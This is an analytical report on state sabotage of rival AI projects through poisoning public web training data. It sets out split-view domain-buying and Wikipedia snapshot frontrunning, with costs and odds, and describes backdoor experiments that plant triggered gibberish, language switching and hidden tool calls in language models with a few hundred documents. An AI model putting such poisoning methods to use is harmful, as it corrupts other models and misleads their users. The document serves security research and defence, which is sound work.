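# Poisoning public training data as state sabotage of rival AI projects

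## How public data reaches an AI model, and what poisoning can do to it

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the poisoner wants. It concerns the makers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because they collect most of their training text from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, and strangers can edit or comment on many pages they do not own. This openness raises the question of whether a government that treats AI as a national rivalry could harm another country's AI project by changing public web pages, without breaking into anything.

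People tampered with shared sources long before language models existed. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia, link farms that skew search rankings, and coordinated posting that fakes a consensus. Someone who follows a doctored search result can judge the page for themselves, but someone who gets an answer from a language model never sees the doctored page, which may have gone into training months before they asked. It is less clear how much of this has already happened. Hershkovitz presents poisoning in the summary as a practical method that is already available, but acknowledges in the chapter on training pipelines that attacks on deployed language models remain "largely theoretical".

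### From a web page to a deployed model

The owner of a gardening site decides what its page on growing tomatoes in clay soil says and whether readers may add comments underneath. The owner can also post a small file asking automated visitors to stay away from listed parts of the site. An outsider can change the page only in ways the owner permits, but can publish a rival tomato page without the owner's permission.

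The next step is the crawl, an automated collection of web pages. AI companies can run their own crawlers, but many start from Common Crawl, the largest public one. Common Crawl is a nonprofit, founded in 2007, that gives its archive away. It describes the archive as holding over 300 billion pages, in a statement reprinted in beSpacific's *Common Crawl*. It has released a new crawl every month from January to September 2026, and lists each at between 1.97 and 2.3 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl ran for two weeks and covered 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of the addresses were ones that no earlier Common Crawl had visited, so a page needs no long history to be included. However, no page is guaranteed a visit in a given month. If the crawler does visit the tomato page, the archive keeps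 the page as it was at that moment, and correcting the page the next morning does not change the archived copy.

Much AI training text comes from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the archive's share at 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three large open collections that researchers use to train models. Commercial developers disclose much less. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which relays a November 2025 investigation in *The Atlantic*, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies the archive has supplied. Common Crawl disputes parts of the *Atlantic* article, especially the charge that it lied to publishers. The list of companies does not establish how much of any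 one commercial model's training data comes from the archive, and Graf and colleagues caution that the big laboratories' own crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope, frequency and filtering.

Developers then extract plain text from the raw pages, dropping menus and other elements outside the main content. Next they begin filtering, which means removing documents before training based on rules, quality scores, source lists or checks for duplicates. In the Dolma 3 pipeline that Graf and colleagues examined, the tomato page would first have to pass blocklists of web addresses and limits on length and repetition, then a language test. A classifier would then score its quality against a threshold for its topic. These checks apply to whole documents and were designed to remove junk. A saboteur has little or no direct control over these steps, because the developer chooses the filters.

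The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of words. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Training on the tomato page makes a tiny change spread across those numbers and mixed with the changes from every other page, so an engineer can't later find a separate entry for the page and delete it. This makes poisoning expensive to fix if it is discovered late. Graf and colleagues note that the remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch.

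At this stage the amount of poison starts to matter. People measure it either as a share of all training data, called the poison rate, or as a count of poisoned documents. A thousand poisoned documents make up 0.1% of a collection of one million documents but only 0.0001% of a collection of one billion. Training on more text therefore protects developers if poisoning depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the count. For backdoors, the evidence leans toward the count. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 documents can be enough.

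A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the later stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, turns it into a usable assistant or agent. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that pretraining uses large quantities of low-quality internet text, while post-training uses small, high-quality sets of model answers and human comparisons. Developers usually prepare the post-training data in private, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, but a backdoor the researchers planted during pretraining survived clean post-training. The finished model then goes directly to users or to other companies that build products on it, and any flaws can go with it.

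A saboteur who poisons public data changes only the public page. By contrast, a thief copies a model and leaves the original unchanged, while an intruder breaks into a developer's systems to change data or parameters. An insider, or an outside contractor who writes fine-tuning examples, abuses access that the developer granted. Poisoning public data requires none of these methods, but the saboteur cannot control what happens to the page after publication.

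### What a poisoner can aim at

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Staheli, 2026), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory researcher's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives a harmless example. Someone spreads posts that tie an uncommon phrase, "symphonic paradox", to a chosen response. After a model trained on those posts is released, a person who types the phrase gets a propaganda message, while everyone else gets ordinary answers. Developers have trouble finding a backdoor because they do not know the trigger, and because a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on the usual tests.

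A poisoner can also try to give a model a false belief about a chosen subject. In Staheli's example, a run of posts links classical music with words like "boring" and "outdated", and the model then gives slanted answers about it. Because the slant doesn't depend on a secret phrase, it can reach anyone who raises the subject. That is a far larger audience than a backdoor reaches, but it includes people who know the subject and may notice the slant. Standard benchmarks may still miss it, because a model can be wrong about one composer or one border dispute without scoring lower on a mathematics test.

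Degradation is a general loss of accuracy or usefulness, with no trigger. A degraded model might make more arithmetic mistakes and write buggier code, whoever uses it and whatever the topic. Hershkovitz groups this with "availability" attacks, which aim to make a system generally unreliable. Graf and colleagues also count a model as degraded if it answers certain phrases with nonsense, but this report calls that a backdoor because the phrases trigger the nonsense. Degradation seems a natural aim for a state that wants to slow a rival down, since it makes the rival's product worse, but it is hard to hide. Developers routinely test their models for general ability, and they have a good chance of noticing before release any loss large enough to hurt the project.

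All three aims involve changing the model, which retrieval manipulation does not do. In retrieval, an assistant looks up web pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer partly on what it finds. If somebody asks about tomorrow's ferry and the assistant opens a page with a false timetable, the answer will be wrong, but the model's parameters stay the same, and once somebody corrects the page, the next user can get the right time. Poisoned training data continues to affect the model even after the original page is gone.

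Vassilev and colleagues draw this line by whether the attacker controls some or all of the training data or an outside resource that the model uses while answering. Hershkovitz uses a looser definition that includes the "upstream knowledge repositories" that systems consult. The narrower definition is better for judging sabotage because the two problems call for different evidence and different repairs. A chatbot that repeats a hostile government's claim may have learned it in training or read it seconds earlier. Asking the question again with web search switched off helps to separate the two, but a false answer without search still does not prove that anyone planted it on purpose.

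### Four conditions for sabotage

States might want to use data poisoning because it takes few resources to carry out but many to detect or undo, and because a planted behaviour can lie dormant until a crisis. Hershkovitz makes these points at length. Poisoning could also appeal to planners who want to hold back a rival's AI programme, and one deterrence proposal already includes degrading training runs.

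Wanting it is a long way from having it. For poisoned public data to work as state sabotage, four conditions must hold:

- Placement: a crawl or some other collection that the rival uses picks up the poison.
- Survival: the poison outlasts filtering and later training.
- Effect: it harms the project in time to matter.
- Containment: it spares the sponsor and third parties.

A government that poisons public data has to care what happens after a crawl collects it. The government has a particular rival in mind and usually a deadline, and its own companies and allies also train on public data. A prankster who slips a joke into a public page can be satisfied to find it in a crawl archive, and loses nothing if the joke never influences a model or influences the wrong one.

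The conditions also compound. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that planted text reaches a training set as a product of three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the chance that an outsider can add text to a given page, the second is the chance that the text survives crawling and extraction, and the third is the chance that it passes the filters. Each factor after the first assumes success at the earlier steps. (Graf and colleagues count capture by the crawler as part of survival; under the four conditions it is the last step of placement.) The product gives only the chance that the text enters the training set, so a state would also have to multiply in the chances that the poison outlasts training, does harm in time and stays confined to its target. If each of the four conditions had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before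 it, all four would hold only one time in sixteen. A saboteur can make up for poor odds at the early steps by trying many pages. This helps much less with containment, because every added page is also available to every other developer's crawler.

The effect of poisoning depends partly on timing. A crawler has to collect the poisoned page, and a developer then has to build a new training set from that crawl, pretrain and post-train a model, and release it. The saboteur does not control when these steps happen and usually cannot observe their timing. Poison in this month's crawl has no effect on a model already in training on last year's text. How much a poisoned model harms the project also depends on when the developer finds the problem. A developer who finds it early may lose a few weeks and some computing time, whereas one who finds it after release may have to withdraw a product that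 other companies depend on.

The shared sources that make poisoning feasible also make it hard to contain. Staheli warns that many leading American developers get a substantial share of their data from the same few web-scraping providers and public collections, creating a "data monoculture" in which one act of poisoning could spread into many supposedly independent models at once. That would suit an attacker who wants to damage American AI as a whole, but it is a serious drawback for a state that is targeting one laboratory or whose own companies download the same archive. Hershkovitz cites NotPetya, the 2017 malware outbreak, as a case of a single exploit spreading far beyond its intended scope. Poison could also spread from one model to another, because developers build on one another's work. Staheli notes that Chinese open-source developers build on American models as well as on each other's,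 and some developers practise distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Poison that a Chinese agency aimed at an American model could therefore end up in a Chinese one.

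## The 2023 study of expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker had access to the training data and studied what poisoning it would do. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get that access. They assumed a fairly unskilled attacker with little money and no inside knowledge, and found two ways for such a person to insert chosen material into datasets that people were downloading at the time.

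### Datasets that are only lists of addresses

Many image collections for AI training are lists of web addresses where the images can be downloaded. LAION-400M, published by the nonprofit LAION, lists about 408 million addresses, each with a caption for the picture that was there when the list was made. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the collection runs a program that downloads the picture at each address, perhaps years after the list was made.

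The maintainer and the downloader therefore see the web at different times and may not see the same content. Suppose a cycling club had 300 photographs on its website in 2021 and then stopped paying for its domain name, so somebody else can now register it. The new owner cannot edit LAION's captions or add addresses to the list, but can choose which picture a downloader receives for the caption "club members at the finish line". Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The new owner doesn't have to guess when a download will happen, because every download after the purchase gets the new picture.

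To measure the exposure, the researchers took ten image datasets released between 2010 and 2022 and looked up every domain in them from two locations, in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains a registrar had for sale, excluding those held by squatters, and ranked them by how many images each dollar would buy.

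By buying expired domains, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.01% to 0.61% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity photographs, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in the English part of LAION's later, much larger collection. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

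The study's best-known figure is that $60 a year would have bought 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. The researchers chose that share because earlier experiments had often needed no more than 0.01% to poison a model trained on uncurated data. For LAION-400M, 0.01% of 408 million is 40,800 images, so $60 is about 0.15 cents per image. For $1,000 the share rises to 0.05%, or 204,000 images, at an average of about 0.5 cents. The additional 163,200 images cost nearly 0.6 cents each, about four times the price per image of the first 40,800, because the buyer has already taken the domains that offered the most images for the money. The published shares are minimums, so the true prices may be a little lower. The supply is also limited, since only 0.71% of LAION-400M, about 2.9 million images, was on expired domains.

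An expired domain is useful to a poisoner only if people still download the dataset's images from it. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, about 15 million a month. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received poisoned images. Some requests could have come from web crawlers or other internet users, so the researchers counted an internet address as a dataset downloader only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. For CC-3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, this test cut 2,401 internet addresses to 64. Even so, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. Carlini's talk abstract, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, reports that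 the team controlled 0.01% of each dataset through the domains it bought, so this share was not only a projection.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack, which should leave a domain that has changed owners and now serves different pictures. In CC-3M they found one such domain, but it belonged to a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found no malicious case among the few thousand domains they sampled. Their search ended in August 2022, so it does not cover later years. An attack would be hard to spot from changed pictures alone, because about 4.2 million of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one picture that had changed since the list came out, mostly for innocent reasons.

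### What the poisoned pictures did to a model

The researchers ran one training experiment, on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced some pictures they could have controlled for $1,000, then trained a small model of the CLIP type, which learns to match pictures with captions. In one test, they tried to make the model attach each of ten labels, such as "apple", to an unrelated picture. In another, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as obscene. Each attempt used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The first test worked for 60% of the targets and the second for about 90%.

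Each test had ten targets, so those rates are rough. A budget of at most $1,000 for ten labels with 1,000 images each allows up to 10 cents per image, about twenty times the bulk price. An attacker who needs images with particular captions has far fewer domains to choose from than one who can use any image.

This is the paper's only direct evidence of an effect on a model, and it concerns wrong labels for a handful of pictures. The study did not include training a language model or testing whether later training would remove the errors. It establishes that an outsider could control part of a dataset cheaply, but a state that wanted to set back a rival's leading AI project would still have to show that this control leads to harm.

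### Edits that last until the next snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' second method doesn't require the attacker to own anything. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, so a false sentence inserted at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone collects the page for training. However, Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling the live site and instead offers them snapshots, also called dumps, which are files containing the text of the whole encyclopedia. If a false sentence is in an article when the snapshot process copies it, the sentence stays in that file even if an editor deletes it from the live page two minutes later. The researchers call an edit made just before the copying "frontrunning".

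Wikipedia's share of training data varies widely. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later open text collection.

In 2022, English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying took nearly a day, so the date alone didn't show when a given article would be copied. However, the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time, so the timing of one run was a good guide to the next. The researchers could reconstruct past copying times with an average error of at most 27 minutes, and most of their predictions for the next run were correct to within roughly 30 minutes.

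They thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to see how long the damage would last. They went through 18 months of existing edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, picked out the reversions by the comments that editors had left, and measured how long each had taken. About 32% had taken more than an hour. They then estimated the share of articles in which a well-timed bad edit would have reached the snapshot:

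A = average over all articles of (1 − p) × t

Here p is the chance that an editor undoes the change before the snapshot process copies the article, and t is 1 if the attacker made the edit before the process reached the article and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier makes it more likely that t is 1 but also raises p, so the attacker has to balance the two. With the best timing, A was 0.065, or 6.5% of articles.

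That is much lower than 32% because the researchers made cautious assumptions. They knew only the interval in which each past copy was made, so they counted an edit as early enough only if it came before the interval began, and as lasting only if it would have survived until the interval ended.

The 6.5% is best read as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, about one in fifteen. Altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia would have required an attempt on every article, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor. To get 250 altered articles into one snapshot at these odds, an attacker would need to make about 3,850 hostile edits in roughly a day, which is hard to hide. Attempts in different months would not add up, because each new snapshot contains the corrected versions of the old pages.

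The estimate could also be too low. It assumes one attempt per article, but a persistent attacker could try again after each reversion. It also relies only on edits that someone noticed and reverted, so it leaves out plausible false statements that no editor ever questions, which an attacker could insert without timing them to a snapshot.

### Why smaller language editions were more exposed

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. According to the paper, small editions are easier to poison mainly because they take less time to copy, which leaves less room for error in predicting when the process will reach each article. They also change less between snapshots, so the pace is steadier from one run to the next. The paper also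 mentions the shortage of volunteers watching small editions as a weakness that attackers could exploit.

The method is unreliable for some of the smallest editions. Where edits are rare, it can place past copying times only within wide intervals, and the study's cautious assumptions then produce very low figures. The low figures for Slovak and Slovenian are therefore not evidence that those editions are safe.

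The vulnerability of small-language Wikipedia editions matters more than their size suggests, because training collections in languages other than English tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. A government trying to influence a model's output in one small language would have fewer pages to change and less competing text to outweigh. But damage confined to that language would hardly slow a rival's AI programme.

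### Hashes, random order and waiting

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed cryptographic hashes as a defense against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single pixel of a picture changes its hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash beside each address, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match.

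Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed is a complete defence against later substitution, but it discards a lot of good data. The study compared the original CC-3M pictures from 2018 with copies downloaded in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have thrown away 1.8 million pictures, probably almost all harmless. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a picture that passes the check. Neither kind of hash helps if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer computed it.

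The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted hashes. Two of the six are Conceptual Captions datasets, including CC-3M, and four are from LAION. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional, and LAION-400M's makers also made their hashes optional, because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Publishing hashes achieves little if downloaders ignore them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

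The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, but its reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. The authors replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked this protection, as did three more that came out after the paper's first release. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the authors' answer matters more for assessing sabotage, because an attacker can exploit a well-understood weakness as long as people leave it unfixed.

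"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests two changes to Wikipedia's snapshot process. The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole run. If editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the run lasts 24 hours, this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%, of articles. The second is to copy each article, wait, and then apply any corrections trusted editors have made since. On English Wikipedia, editors had caught about half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so a day's wait would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth.

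The random order makes each run longer, while the waiting period makes the files a day older and requires somebody to decide which editors to trust. Neither drawback looks large for a file that developers use for months. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

### Changes since the study

LAION went furthest. In December 2023 it withdrew LAION-5B, its largest collection, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in it. LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. To clean it, LAION compared lists of hashes of known illegal images with hashes it had computed in March 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' study. The links come from crawls up to September 2022, so more of the domains will have lapsed by now, and the list gets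 easier to poison every year for downloaders who don't check the files. The collection supplies a hash of each image file with its address, as heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* confirms, and checking these hashes protects downloaders.

Governments have also taken up the findings. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. CISA's *AI Data Security* describes the guidance as covering data risks from development through to operation. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, reports that it covers both split-view and frontrunning poisoning and advises organisations to prefer model suppliers who can formally certify the integrity of their data. The magazine also says malicious actors "have been seen using" both methods. Carlini and colleagues' search does not support that claim, since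 its only match was a squatter's advertisement.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an engineering work log from 2025, describes moving the snapshots to a new data pipeline so that Wikimedia can guarantee reliable service and switch off the old system. Wikimedia now directs users of its download page to the new files and says its snapshots are monthly.

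The 6.5% estimate therefore describes a process that Wikimedia is retiring, not today's exposure. Frontrunning may still be possible, because the new files also carry set dates, such as the batch that Wikimedia dated 1 January 2026. Its success would depend on whether an outsider can predict when the system reads a particular article, and whether the system waits for corrections before it finalizes the text.

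Wikimedia also publishes checksums, which are hashes of the snapshot files that let a downloader confirm that a file arrived intact. In September 2025, users reported to Wikimedia that the checksum files for an English Wikipedia snapshot were far too small (Wikimedia, 2025). Checksums can't detect a false sentence that was already in an article when Wikimedia made the file.

Developers now have less reason to depend on the public snapshot. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers bulk copies on the customer's schedule, single articles on request, and a live stream of every change. An attacker who knows only the public calendar cannot tell when such a customer will take its copy. In the live stream, a reversion arrives shortly after the edit it undoes, so the poison lasts only if the developer finalizes its training text between the two. Other companies seem to ignore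 the official files. According to an opinion article in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, bots collecting AI training data account for an unknown part of the site's apparent readership, and Wikimedia's detection misses many of them. A bot that copies live pages at unannounced times is hard to frontrun, but it also collects any vandalism present when it visits.

### What a government could add

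A government has far more money than the attacker in the study, but money alone would only let it control more of the training data, up to a limit. An unlimited budget for expired domains, rather than $1,000, would have raised the controllable share of LAION-400M from 0.05% to at most 0.71%. Most of that extra share would have been unnecessary, since the CLIP test needed only 1,000 images per target.

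A government's other powers matter more than its money. Carlini and colleagues left out attackers who break into websites, put pressure on their owners or alter unencrypted traffic on its way to the downloader. A state can do all three, and it has legal authority over hosting companies on its territory. It could therefore tamper with pictures from working websites as well as those on lapsed domains it could buy. If the dataset has hashes and downloaders check them, the altered pictures would still fail the check.

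Wikipedia's defences depend on people, so a state's resources matter much more there. The 89.5% figure assumes that an attacker cannot keep restoring a bad edit from fresh accounts, but an agency with paid staff could do that. The waiting period relies on trusted editors, and a government could try to get its own people into that group over time. It could also stop timing its edits to the snapshots and try to make edits that last. Pro-Russian websites have gained links in Wikipedia articles this way, as a later section describes. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also mentions a defence for the open web, which is to accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many separate sites. A lone attacker would struggle to fake this, but a government that runs hundreds of sites might manage it.

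None of these powers lets a government find out what its rival collects. Split-view poisoning depends on a public list of addresses that other people download later. A laboratory that runs its own crawl and keeps the text has no gap between listing and downloading, and it needn't publish the addresses or the dates. Common Crawl's archive has no such gap either, because it holds the captured pages themselves. To poison these collections, a saboteur has to alter a page before the crawler arrives, without knowing which pages will be used. These collections are also harder to defend because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to undo bad changes.

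Split-view poisoning does offer a government one possible advantage, because a domain's owner could in principle poison some downloads and spare others. An edit in a public snapshot reaches everyone who downloads it. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" notes that downloaders trust a website to send everyone the same file. The owner would have to recognise the rival among the visitors, but in the study's logs, 77% of the traffic to the purchased domains carried the same identifier because so many people were using the same download program. Downloaders could also discover the difference by comparing their copies, and the paper recommends public records of dataset contents that would make such comparisons routine.

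## The 250-document experiment and how long a backdoor lasts

Poisoning a training set helps a saboteur only if there is enough poison to change the model and the change lasts until people use the model. Researchers used to express "enough" as a percentage, often 0.1% of the training data. For a training set of 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which gave evidence for measuring poison by the number of documents instead.

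### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set held about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, going as low as 6 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

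The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a made-up keyword and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into random word fragments after the keyword. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the team chose gibberish because it is a clear target and they could measure it directly on a pretrained model. Researchers can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only after training the model further for that task.

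The measure was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A text in which every token had a one-in-20 chance has a perplexity of 20. Random fragments have a far higher perplexity because their earlier tokens don't help predict the next one. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because an increase that large means the text is noticeably damaged.

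With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the 13-billion-parameter model. In Anthropic's charts, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and between roughly 400 and 520 for the other three. Using 500 documents made the backdoor appear earlier in training, but the gibberish was no worse in the larger models. The charts also suggest that 100 documents failed because the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models showed almost no effect until they had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the effect grew steeply.

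The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. In a hypothetical training run of 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up 0.0000028%, or one token in about 36 million. That run is far beyond what the study tested, with about 58 times as much data as its largest training set. The ratio of data to model size could also fall outside the twofold variation the study tested, because a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need at least 375 billion parameters to stay within it.

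For a government, it may not matter much whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. If an attacker had to keep the share at 0.00016%, a 15-trillion-token run would require about 14,400 poisoned documents instead of 250, and a state agency could write either number. The old assumption of 0.1% would require nearly nine million documents. Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty is getting their pages into the training set. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

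### How far the rule extends

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from released intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. In another test, they used only poisoned samples to train copies of Pythia taken from about a quarter of the way through its original training, from halfway, and from near the end. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, regardless of how much training on clean text came before.

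Each batch held 1,024 samples, so four batches contain about 4,100, many more than 250. Bunching may explain part of the difference, since models needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate parameter updates. Poisoned web pages would normally be scattered through the training data, which favours the attacker. But the figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one way of training, and other behaviours can need far more.

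The rule also held in fine-tuning, a stage that someone who can only publish web pages usually can't access. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. The team also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

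The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. When the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. An outsider can't control this setting and generally doesn't know its value.

The researchers fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, with n for the total number of examples and β for the number of poisoned ones:

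success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Every extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth and pushes the success rate towards 1. The total n has so little influence that the formula requires only about five more poisoned examples for a dataset 100 times as large. The paper warns that many other formulas would fit about as well. This one also predicts 80% success at 30 to 40 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments needed, so its general shape is more reliable than its exact numbers.

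A later experiment with AI agents supports the rule, but with a much higher threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 models from successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

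Clean data can help create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set may fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. The poisoned examples alone don't establish which feature should set off the behaviour. The clean examples lack the trigger, so training on both teaches the model to link the behaviour to it. These fine-tuning results do not establish that adding ordinary web text strengthens poison in pretraining, but they suggest that inspecting examples one at a time can miss a backdoor that the whole dataset will produce.

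### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues also measured how long the German backdoor lasted. Once its success rate was nearly 100%, they trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though three test cases were too few to explain the differences. In a separate run, they gave the nearly finished model five batches of poison and then completed its original training. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each drop of the same size took more steps than the one before, and the backdoor had not fully disappeared by the end.

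The same clean training made the backdoor harder to find by accident. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing that but still responded to the real trigger some of the time.

The backdoor was much less durable under training aimed at the planted behaviour. The team built a small dataset of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. The test favoured the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would train against it only by luck, or because ordinary safety training happened to cover it.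 Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

Two papers from 2024 had already studied whether planted behaviours survive later training, and they reached different conclusions about the most dangerous ones. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models clean post-training, first on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. When given a trigger, the models produced gibberish, in some cases for every prompt, or repeated private text from earlier in the conversation. Without any trigger, they favoured a chosen product or a false fact. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not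 measurably survive.

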